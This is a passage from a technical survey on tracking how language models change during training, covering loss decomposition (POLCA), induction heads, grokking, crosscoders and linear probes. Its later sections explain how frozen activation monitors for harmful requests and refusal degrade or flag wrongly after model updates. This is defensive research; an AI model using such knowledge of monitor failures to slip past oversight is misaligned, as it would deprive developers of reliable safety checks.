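The directions come from the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. For each pair of weights, it gives how fast the slope along one changes as the other moves. A small movement along an eigenvector of the Hessian changes the slope only along that same direction, and the matching eigenvalue is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes. The loss surface bends most sharply along the top eigenvectors, which Kangaslahti and colleagues expect to mark potential decision boundaries.

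A model with 9.5 million weights has a Hessian with about 90 trillion entries, so POLCA never writes it out and instead uses an algorithm that needs only the product of the Hessian with a given vector. At the first of the selected checkpoints, it takes the top eigenvector. At each later one, it excludes the directions already chosen and takes the top eigenvector of what remains, so all the directions are at right angles to each other. Finally, it filters out oscillating directions. This filter compares the end of training with the beginning, so POLCA as published works only on finished runs.

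Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the weights move by some vector Δ. For an example x with gradient gₓ and a direction b of length one, the first-order share is

(b·gₓ)(b·Δ),

the slope of that example's loss along b multiplied by the distance the model moved along b.

Suppose a model moves 0.1 along each of two directions, u and v, in each of four intervals. For one token, the slope of the loss along u is −1, −1, −8 and −1, and the slope along v is 1, 1, 8 and 1. The model still moves along v because doing so lowers the loss on other tokens.

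| Interval | Share of u | Share of v | Change in the token's loss | Running total for u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | −1.1 |

The running total for u shows the jump in the third interval. Neither the average loss nor a clustering of single-token loss curves could show it, because the token's own loss never changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues cluster these running totals with HDBSCAN separately for each direction, so a token can belong to different groups in different directions. Before clustering each direction, they remove tokens whose total rises along it. In the example, they would keep the token for u and discard it for v.

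Because they chose directions where the loss surface bends sharply, they add a second-order term equal to half the curvature times the square of the distance moved. A movement of 0.5 down a slope of −1 should lower the loss by 0.5. If the curvature is 4, the second-order term is ½ × 4 × 0.5² = +0.5, which cancels that decrease. Computing the curvature for every token would take too much computation, so they estimate it from the average curvature, scaled by how much the token's own slope changed relative to the average slope. The derivation assumes that the Hessian of a single example has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian of the whole dataset, which they say is unlikely. In practice the term made little difference.

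### Carrying the one

The main test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 5,000 output digits through 10,000 training steps, using 50 directions. The paper's text gives the measurement interval as 20 steps, but its list of settings gives 5. The researchers clustered the digits without using information about which ones received a carry from the column to the right. They then used that information to calculate each cluster's purity, the fraction of its digits that received a carry.

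They also counted clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning that the tokens' breakthroughs came, on average, after step 1,000, where the average loss levels off. They dated each token's breakthrough by its point of greatest acceleration. The table gives the purest carry cluster for each method, the share of all carry digits that this cluster contained (outliers excluded), and the share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs.

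| What they clustered | Highest carry purity | Share of carries found | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss of each token | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| Loss change allocation, 50 largest weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| Squared slope along the Hessian directions | 0.664 | 0.947 | 0.284 |
| POLCA, 50 random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, Hessian directions from shuffled checkpoints | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.304 |
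| POLCA, first-order term only | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |

Clustering the exact loss separated digits by column but did not isolate carrying. If the numbers are drawn evenly, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry, so a purity of 0.514 is hardly better than picking those digits at random. POLCA's best cluster consisted almost entirely of carries, so an analyst who had not thought of carrying as a separate skill could have discovered it from that cluster.

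The comparison somewhat favors POLCA. Its score comes from the best cluster across up to 50 clusterings, while the exact loss had only one clustering. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the clustering settings for performance on this task, and chose the Hessian directions over several alternatives because they did best on it. The figures for loss change allocation come from only 50 of 9.5 million weights, those largest at the end of training, so they are weak evidence of what the full method could find.

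The row for random directions includes a cluster with a purity of 0.902, even though fifty random directions in a space of 9.5 million dimensions capture only about five millionths of the squared length of a typical movement, and so almost none of the change in the loss. This is probably because tokens that need the same skill have similar gradients, and therefore similar curves along almost any direction. A pure cluster is therefore good evidence that its tokens have something in common, but weak evidence that the model learned the skill by moving along the direction that produced the cluster.

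### Forty million parameters and Wikipedia

Ordinary text comes with no correct answers to check the results against. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and measured the loss on 12,600 tokens every 200 steps. For each direction, they discarded on average more than half of the tokens because the loss on those tokens had risen along it.

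They labelled the clusters by grammar, using a program that tagged the part of speech of each token and the three tokens before it. For each of these four positions, they looked for the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster and rejected any label that needed more than two tags. Then they read the ten examples closest to the cluster's centre and refined the label by hand. Four of the 30 directions failed the oscillation filter, and 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

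One cluster contained tokens where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, one cluster contained phrases that rename the noun before them and a second contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. When one of these clusters improved, the other got worse. Clustering the exact loss found only a simple skill, continuing nouns made up of several tokens, and found breakthroughs only very early in training.

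This evidence is weaker than the addition results. Some tags are so common that a random group of tokens might also pass the 70% rule, and the paper gives no random baseline for the 22 directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-refined labels are hard to verify automatically. Part-of-speech tags also can't describe skills that depend on meaning, which are mostly the skills a safety monitor would need to detect.

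### Dating a change is not showing that it was sudden

The acceleration formula picks out a step on any curve, so even a gradual change can count as a hidden breakthrough. For example, a loss that falls along an S-shaped curve centred on step 5,000 might take about 4,400 steps to get from 10% to 90% of the way down, which is nearly half of a 10,000-step run. The curve bends most sharply near steps 3,700 and 6,300. Both are well past step 1,000, so the change would count as a hidden breakthrough whichever bend the formula selected.

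The formula's sign also determines whether its maximum marks the start or the end of a drop. If a loss reads 3, 3, 1, 1 at successive intervals, the formula as written gives −2 at the second reading, where the drop begins, and +2 at the third, where it ends. The maximum therefore marks the end, and flipping the sign makes it mark the start.

The random directions provide a partial control. The same formula found hidden breakthroughs in only 3% of their clusters, so it doesn't automatically produce late dates. The late dates seem to come from the choice of directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect this too, since the squared slope along the same directions scored 0.284 without any information about how far the model moved. But they picked one direction every 200 steps, so about nine in ten come from checkpoints after step 1,000. They chose each direction because the loss curved sharply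 along it at that checkpoint. That selection might favour late dates, although the paper notes that breakthroughs along a direction don't line up with the checkpoint it came from.

The plotted curves show some steep drops, so the claim may well be right for many clusters. The share of 0.355 can't establish it, because a change didn't have to be large or brief to count. The ratio of 22.6 in the logic-task experiment is more informative, since it compares how long the changes took.

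Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that they tested POLCA only on small language models. They also note that computing Hessian eigenvectors becomes more demanding as models grow, as does saving checkpoints often enough to give the clustering a clear signal. They think directions that take less compute to find would probably work, because cluster purity fell only slightly in their comparisons. This is better evidence for finding skills than for finding late changes, where random directions lost more than 90% of the hidden breakthroughs. They also leave open which set of directions is best. A Hessian eigenvector may mix several concepts, just as a single weight can, and directions that aren't at right angles might separate them better.

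*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* avoids the Hessian by splitting the loss by layer. It estimates how much the average training update to a given layer helped each prediction. It then groups predictions that the layer's updates helped at the same times, adding groups until the next would explain less than 3% of the variation. In a small transformer that learned to write numbers as English words, this gave 13 groups. Three were almost complete by the first saved checkpoint, and the others formed in separate bands between about 250 and 1,500 steps. The method assumes that a prediction can't partly belong to a group. Nobody has yet shown that the groups recur when the model is trained again, or that the method works on natural language.

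Like every other way of dividing the loss, POLCA records nothing when a model moves in a direction where the slope of the loss is zero, even if it moves a long way. Naidu and colleagues found that the features that formed before the loss fell represented intermediate steps of an algorithm, which don't improve the output by themselves. Removing individual features worsened performance on the task, so the model did depend on them. Finding such features while the loss is still flat requires measuring the components themselves.

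## Tracking heads, features and weights over time

To follow a component through training, an analyst chooses a number that describes what the component does and computes it on the same test inputs at every checkpoint. Each component needs its own curve, since averaging over components hides a jump just as averaging over inputs does. The best-known results date from 2022 to 2024 and come mostly from small models whose checkpoints researchers examined after training. Later work has extended these results and corrected some of the explanations.

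### Induction heads

In the token sequence A B C A B, the next token is C if the pattern repeats. A transformer can predict this with two attention heads in different layers. The first, the previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding C also records that it follows B. The second, the induction head, is in a later layer. At the final B, it matches the current token against this copied information, attends to the C that followed the earlier B, and makes C more likely as the next token.

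The procedure works whatever A, B and C are, so researchers test for it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing a language doesn't help. At each position, a head divides a total attention weight of 1 among the current and earlier tokens. The previous-token score is the average weight on the token immediately before. The prefix-matching score is the average weight on the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. If a head at the final B puts 0.85 of its attention on C, that position contributes 0.85 to the average. A head that spread its attention evenly over 75 tokens would score about 0.013.

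Both scores take little computation, since the model only has to process a few short sequences at each checkpoint. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) averages the prefix-matching score over five random sequences. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads, about 3% of the heads reach 0.3 and some reach 0.98.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that matches prefixes and makes the token it attends to more likely. The prefix-matching score measures only the first property. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that match prefixes but make the matched token less likely, and a monitor that reads only attention weights would count these as induction heads. The 2024 paper, however, argues that a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify an induction head.

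When Olsson and colleagues scored every head, the induction heads' scores rose abruptly in the same window of training as the in-context learning score. One-layer models never formed induction heads, because the two-step circuit needs more than one layer. The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused in-context learning to improve, since the models might have learned at that point to combine layers in general, with induction heads as one of several results.

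To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them. A head normally compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it might attend to. In the modified models, each head had one extra trainable number that let it blend a token's key with the key of the token before, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than their unmodified versions had. The researchers also removed heads from trained models one at a time. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence remained mainly correlational.

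Like the in-context learning score, these scores can miss other changes. In a six-layer model, one head developed in the second half of training, and removing it had an effect similar to reversing the whole transition. It wasn't an induction head, and Olsson and colleagues list it as unexplained.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) applied the two scores to public checkpoints of five Pythia models. After 1.07 billion tokens, the highest previous-token score was 0.37, while the highest prefix-matching score was 0.019. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the prefix-matching score was 0.93. This order makes the previous-token head a candidate for early warning. Because the token count doubled between the two checkpoints, the readings can't show how abruptly the prefix-matching score rose. The 70-million-parameter model later lost part of the ability. Its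 prefix-matching score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, a decline an analyst would have missed by stopping measurement once the heads had formed.

### Four heads in 144

Suppose a model has 12 layers of 12 heads, each starting with a prefix-matching score of 0.05. Then four heads, about the same share as in Llama 3 8B, jump to 0.93. The table compares this with two other cases.

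| Scores | Mean | Highest score | Heads at 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 144 heads at 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Four heads rise to 0.93 | 0.074 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Every head rises to 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Four rise to 0.93, the rest slip to 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.93 | 4 |

The mean rises by only 0.024, even though each of the four heads gains 0.88. With precise measurements, an analyst would notice the rise but couldn't tell it from a slight drift in every head. In the last row, the mean doesn't change.

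The highest score and the count both reveal the four heads, but neither would show one induction head taking over from another, because both numbers would stay the same. A separate curve for each head would show it, but testing 144 curves at every checkpoint brings back the problem of multiple tests.

### Grokking and its progress measures

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes what forms inside a grokking network during the long delay before it succeeds on new examples. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon answered all of those correctly but took around 10,000 epochs to succeed on the rest.

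The finished network treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For inputs a and b, it scores each candidate answer c with waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is a whole number that sets the frequency. Every wave peaks at 1 for the right answer. One wave separates neighbouring answers poorly, since with k = 14 an answer that is off by one still gets 0.71. The network combined five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

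Nanda and colleagues used these key frequencies to define two progress measures. For restricted loss, they compute the loss using only the parts of the network's output scores that belong to the key frequencies. This loss falls as the circular mechanism improves. For excluded loss, they remove only those parts and compute the loss on the training pairs. This loss rises as the network comes to depend on the mechanism instead of on memorised answers.

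| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Most of the internal change happened during 8,000 epochs in which training and test loss stayed flat. Test performance improved suddenly later, when weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, removed the memorised solution.

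These measures explain a finished run, but they would have been hard to use during it. Nanda and colleagues read the five frequencies off the trained network, so someone watching the run would not have known which ones to keep. They also tracked the Gini coefficient, which measures how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, without needing to know which ones. It rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. They add that they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen, and that analyzing one small network took a lot of manual work.

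Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, track the same task with a measure that doesn't require the final frequencies. They compute the fraction of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on the sum a + b. An analyst still has to know that the task is addition, but not how the network will solve it. Even an ideal network of one common theoretical type would score only 0.4 out of 1, because its neurons also respond to other combinations of a and b.

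Twenty small networks were trained to add modulo 31 and examined from update 4,500 to 12,000, a window fixed before the runs. Throughout that window, every network answered all its training examples correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90%, and the measure rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. A probe, which is a separate readout fitted to the activations, reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. In a one-block transformer, the training loss even rose as accuracy on new pairs approached 100%.

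The training method makes this result easier to produce. Each update moves the weights a fixed distance, however small the gradient is, so they keep moving when the loss is flat. Developers also don't normally train on 31 numbers. But the loss was flat well above zero, so we can't ignore a plateau by assuming that the loss has no room left to fall.

### Attention to grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports that an internal change in BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, preceded a change in its behaviour. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in linking grammatically related words. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", for example, a head might connect "nests" to its verb, "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by how often the best-suited heads attended to the correct grammatical partner,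 as marked in 1,000 annotated newspaper documents.

In each of three training runs, this score spiked at the start of a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The model improved sharply only after the spike on BLiMP, which tests whether it prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. Chen and colleagues dated both changes by their greatest acceleration, using the same formula as Kangaslahti and colleagues. Here the plotted curves support the claim that the changes were sudden, and the spike came first in all three runs.

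They tested whether the grammar ability depends on the attention structure by adding a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The table gives results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language tasks that the model gets some further training for. Guessing would score 0.5 on BLiMP.

| Attention to grammatical partners | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
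|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither sudden change clearly appeared, and the model's grammar was worse. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this, since the reward raised the loss much more but didn't change the BLiMP score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. That is a little strong, because the penalised model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing, and they acknowledge that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. They also found no correlation between the structure score and grammatical ability across training runs, so a finished model with a higher score doesn't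 necessarily have better grammar.

Penalizing the structure for the first 3,000 steps slightly lowered the loss, but the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues had also chosen that length because it gave the best loss. They think the structure competes with another useful strategy, which appears at around 6,000 steps when the penalty is on. When they kept the penalty on well past that point, the spike in attention structure never came. The worst models were those in which they lifted the penalty in the middle of the transition. This gives developers a reason to be careful about changing training settings as soon as a monitor detects a change.

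### Sharp totals from gradual components

A model can also change sharply when every component changes gradually. Adding components together can't cause this. If several curves rise from zero, the slope of their sum relative to its final height is a weighted average of the curves' own relative slopes, so it never exceeds the largest of them.

A behaviour that depends on the product of several steadily changing quantities can change more abruptly than any of them. Suppose three quantities each rise steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps. Each takes 800 steps to get from 0.1 to 0.9, but their product takes only about 500. Training can sharpen the change further. The benefit of improving one factor is proportional to the product of the other two, so training barely improves any of them while all three are close to zero, and each improves faster as the others grow.

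Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, attribute the sudden formation of induction heads to an interaction of this sort. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on short sequences containing two labelled images and a third image of the same class as one of them. Because the labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, the model could find the third image's label only in the context. Its accuracy stayed at 50% while it was effectively guessing between the two labels, then rose suddenly to 99.99%.

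All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone gave about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference, so a researcher who tested components only by removing them one at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of those seven mattered.

When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head active, the jump came later but still occurred, so the number of heads didn't explain why the change was sudden. To look for the cause, they held chosen activations at fixed values throughout training, which let them study one part of the circuit while another was already in place. They identified three subcircuits that develop smoothly, and suggest that the interaction between them produces the jump. One subcircuit copies the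 label to the output once the head has found it. Most earlier work had concentrated on how the head finds the label and assumed that copying it was easy. The prefix-matching score also leaves out copying, since it measures only where a head attends.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer's weights to 19 numbers. Three grow much larger than the rest and together form an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head emerged in much the same way, and slightly sooner. Three quantities are therefore enough for the transition in this setting. This fits the explanation by interaction, but the task is far simpler than predicting text.

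### The local learning coefficient

All of these scores require a guess about what the component does. The local learning coefficient instead measures the shape of the loss around the current weights. Imagine all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most ε higher than the present one. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region shrinks too, roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the coefficient. If two weights both matter and the loss forms an ordinary bowl, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss ignores the second weight, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = ½. A low coefficient means that many different settings work about equally well, and a rise suggests that the model has come to depend on more precise settings.

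Researchers can't measure this volume directly in a model with millions of weights, so they move the weights around near the checkpoint in small noisy steps and record the average rise in loss. A common estimate multiplies that rise by n/ln n, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and an average rise of 0.02, the estimate is about 22. Each checkpoint needs many such steps, so this takes much more computation than an attention score. The result also depends on the size of the steps and how far the weights are allowed to move. The definition assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true mid-training.

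Howe describes work by Hoogland and colleagues that used the coefficient after training had finished to detect stages of development. When computed for a whole model, however, the coefficient is another aggregate. A small circuit may barely affect it, and one mechanism could replace another equally complex one without changing it. Letting only one head's weights vary gives a separate coefficient for that head, but the sampling has to be repeated for every head. Even then, the coefficient can show that the head has changed, but not what it now does.

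### Crosscoders across checkpoints

Crosscoders can find features without researchers having to guess their function first, and then follow them from one checkpoint to another. They build on sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints, because if each checkpoint had its own autoencoder, feature 500 in one dictionary would have no particular relation to feature 500 in the next. Each feature has one strength for a given piece of text, shared by all the checkpoints, and a separate vector for each checkpoint. The crosscoder reconstructs a checkpoint's activations by multiplying each feature's strength by its vector for that checkpoint and adding up the results. If a feature's vector is close to zero at the first checkpoint and long at the second,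 the feature probably appeared between them.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this method on Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. To study how the models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects, they also estimated how much each feature mattered for that task by approximating how far the model would shift towards the wrong verb form if the feature were set to zero. If the shift is 0.1 at the first checkpoint, 0.2 at the second and 0.7 at the third, the feature's shares are 10%, 20% and 70%, so most of its importance came late.

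The Pythia model's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed stable up to 286 billion, but its features kept changing. Many of the 100 most important features mattered almost exclusively at 4 billion tokens or almost exclusively at 286 billion. Early features often detected particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones detected grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. BLOOM, a multilingual model, had similar accuracy at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but the later checkpoint shared noticeably more features across languages, especially those written in the Latin script.

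This is some of the best evidence that a language model's internal workings can change while its score on a task stays level, but it doesn't show that the change was sudden. The last two Pythia checkpoints are 282 billion tokens apart, so the features could have changed gradually between them. Bayazit and colleagues also chose their checkpoints by looking for shifts in accuracy and activation similarity, and they warn that this choice can influence the findings. The similarity check takes much less compute and could help decide where to look first, but it averages over many inputs.

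Training a crosscoder for a model of this size took roughly 6 hours on one high-end processor for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. Comparing many checkpoints of a model with more than 7 billion parameters would be difficult. The crosscoders also covered only the middle layer, so they couldn't detect a change confined to another layer. They could also have missed changes in whatever their reconstructions of the activations left out. When Bayazit and colleagues ran the models on the reconstructed activations, the loss usually rose by less than 0.2 nats, and by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart.

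Another weakness of the importance shares is that they ignore whether a feature helps or harms. If a feature supports the right verb at one checkpoint and the wrong verb equally strongly at the next, each checkpoint gets a share of 50%, just as it would if the feature's effect hadn't changed. Anyone using crosscoders to look for reversals in behaviour would have to keep the sign of each feature's effect.

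## Reading internal states with probes and fixed directions

An analyst uses a probe to look for a chosen property in a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. A crosscoder instead finds features that the analyst must then interpret. Probing takes far less computation, so it is practical to repeat at every checkpoint, but it can only detect changes in properties that somebody thought to label.

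### Fitting a probe

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a truth probe to 1,600 labelled statements, half of them true, about cities, Spanish translations, number comparisons and general facts. The variety matters because a probe fitted only to statements about cities might learn something specific to cities.

Next, the analyst decides where to read the activations. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, since by then the model has processed the whole input. At one layer and one position, the activations are a list of numbers x. A linear probe computes

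w·x + b

and answers "true" if the result is positive. The fitting procedure chooses the direction w and the offset b that best separate the two labels. A more flexible classifier might score higher, but it might also work out the property for itself instead of finding it in the model.

The choice of layer can inflate the score. If an analyst tries 32 layers and reports the one that did best on the test inputs, its score is partly due to luck. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) excluded one of their own older results for this reason. It is safer to choose the layer on one set of inputs and measure accuracy on another.

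A probe's accuracy also needs a suitable baseline. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models prompts that assigned tasks to names, then trained probes to predict which task belonged to a given name. In one experiment, each prompt used six of 25 tasks. Guessing among all 25 would be right 4% of the time, but a probe that detected only which six tasks were in the prompt, and not which name went with which task, could reach 16.7% by guessing among those six.

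Another safeguard is a control task, in which the analyst fits the same kind of probe to meaningless labels. For example, each name could get a random label that it keeps in every prompt. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on the real ones, it is probably memorising names. Naidu and colleagues used a different control, fitting their probes to a model with the same architecture but random weights. That model had learned nothing, so anything the probes could read from it came from the input and the architecture.

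The analyst then measures the probe's accuracy on the same held-out test inputs at every checkpoint. The analyst can either keep the w and b fitted at one checkpoint (a frozen probe) or fit new ones at every checkpoint (a refitted probe).

### Frozen and refitted probes

Suppose an analyst fits a probe at step 10,000 and returns at step 20,000. The two labels are equally common, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

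| Probe at step 10,000 | Same probe, frozen, at step 20,000 | Refitted probe at step 20,000 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | No change that either probe can detect |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | The representation moved |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | The representation reversed along the probe's direction |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.56 | Linearly readable information was lost |
| 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.88 | The information became readable |

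An analyst who always refits the probe would see about 0.90 in each of the first three rows and miss two reorganisations. With only the frozen probe, the analyst couldn't tell the second row from the fourth. The third row resembles what Lampinen and colleagues saw within a single conversation, when their probe classed answers as factual at first and as non-factual later. In the fourth row, the model may still hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

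Fine-tuning often moves representations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusal in two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways. Some updates only quantised the weights (stored them with less precision). Others used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

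Duan scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1–3% after quantisation. Refitting 42 of the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still in the models.

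Which probes degraded didn't depend simply on what the fine-tuning targeted. Probes for personal data had large drops in 57% of cases and probes for refusal in only 8%, even though some of the fine-tuning was meant to change refusal. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe still works because an update targeted something else, or that it is broken because the update retrained the behaviour it detects. Duan compared models only before and after each update, so his results don't show whether the representations changed suddenly.

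*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports examples of both movement and loss. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. A linear map with an offset, fitted without labels to the old and new activations on the same inputs, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of what the probes had lost, so the representation had been stretched as well as turned.

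A training objective that pulled each activation towards a reconstruction of itself from a text description erased facts that probes had been able to read. Refitted probes failed too, yet perplexity, which is the model's average loss on another scale, stayed the same. This is a clear case of an average concealing lost information, although it came from synthetic data and an unusual objective that discards whatever the description leaves out.

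Ordinary updates can both move information within a model and remove some of it. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The score of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of refitted probes fell from 0.864 to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half the drop, but Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against concluding that half was movement and half was loss, because a refitted probe can also do worse when the same information has become harder to learn from a limited number of examples. They acknowledge that some of the code and data behind these figures is not yet public.

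A probe can still work after the model has trained for much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe for predicting benchmark performance, trained at step 400,000 of one model's pretraining, still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Another probe design in the same paper dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints, so researchers need to measure how long each frozen probe lasts.

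In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026), Chandrasekhar and Melnyk avoid fitting by choosing 256 random directions before training and never adjusting them, so any change in the readings must come from the model. They tested whether the readings correlated with the size of the finished model's error on each input. In a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the average squared correlation rose from 0.018 to 0.026 over training, but in an image classifier similar measures stayed near their starting levels. The readings from random directions and from refitted probes sometimes developed differently. Correlations this small would make a random direction a poor way to detect changes in any particular property, but it can help check whether an apparent change came from refitting.

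### The same ranking, the wrong threshold

A frozen probe can also fail while its AUROC stays almost the same. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so it doesn't change if a model update adds the same amount to every score. But a deployed monitor compares each score with a fixed threshold, so that shift can change which examples it flags.

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, and a developer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so that the monitor flags 1% of these requests. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the monitor flags about 15% of harmless requests, even though harmful requests still score above harmless ones as often as before.

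Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured shifts like this in 18 comparisons across 16 public model updates. The share of harmless requests flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the comparisons where the threshold failed, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria wouldn't have marked any probe as stale.

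A developer can choose a new threshold without new labels by scoring a stored set of harmless requests with the updated model. The same scores can also reveal that the flagging rate has changed. In the first group of updates, Shire and Kim estimated the new rate from the mean and spread of the scores. Their check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC caught only 2%. The check also correctly cleared 90% of the other cases. Anyone using a frozen probe to look for internal changes should therefore record the mean and spread of its scores as well as its accuracy.

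### Readable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract some information from the activations, but the model may not use that information. Ravulapalli and Chadha also show that a model can use the information and still answer incorrectly in cases where a probe is correct.

In their example, a model chooses between answers 0 and 1. It always scores answer 0 at 0, and it scores answer 1 at −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct. The model therefore always picks 0, while a probe of its internal state could pick the right answer every time. The score for answer 1 also contains all the information, even though the model's choices make it look as if that information never reached the output. In a finished Pythia model, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a classifier reading the output scores did about as well on the model's mistakes as one reading its internal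 state.

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers remove it and measure the damage. This is called ablation. Naidu and colleagues replace the activations x with the nearest point where the probe is completely undecided:

x* = x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²)w.

If w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the probe's score is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25. The formula subtracts 0.4 times w from x, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), with a score of zero. The rest of the model then runs on the altered activations. Any change might do some damage, so the researchers also remove random directions for comparison.

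### Quiet features

Naidu and colleagues trained small transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition, multiplication and breadth-first search, which explores a network of points level by level. On six of the tasks, the loss barely fell over a wide range of computing budgets and then dropped quickly. The researchers fitted probes for the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would need, such as the carry in addition. They fitted a separate probe for every layer and token position, using 10,000 examples that the model hadn't trained on.

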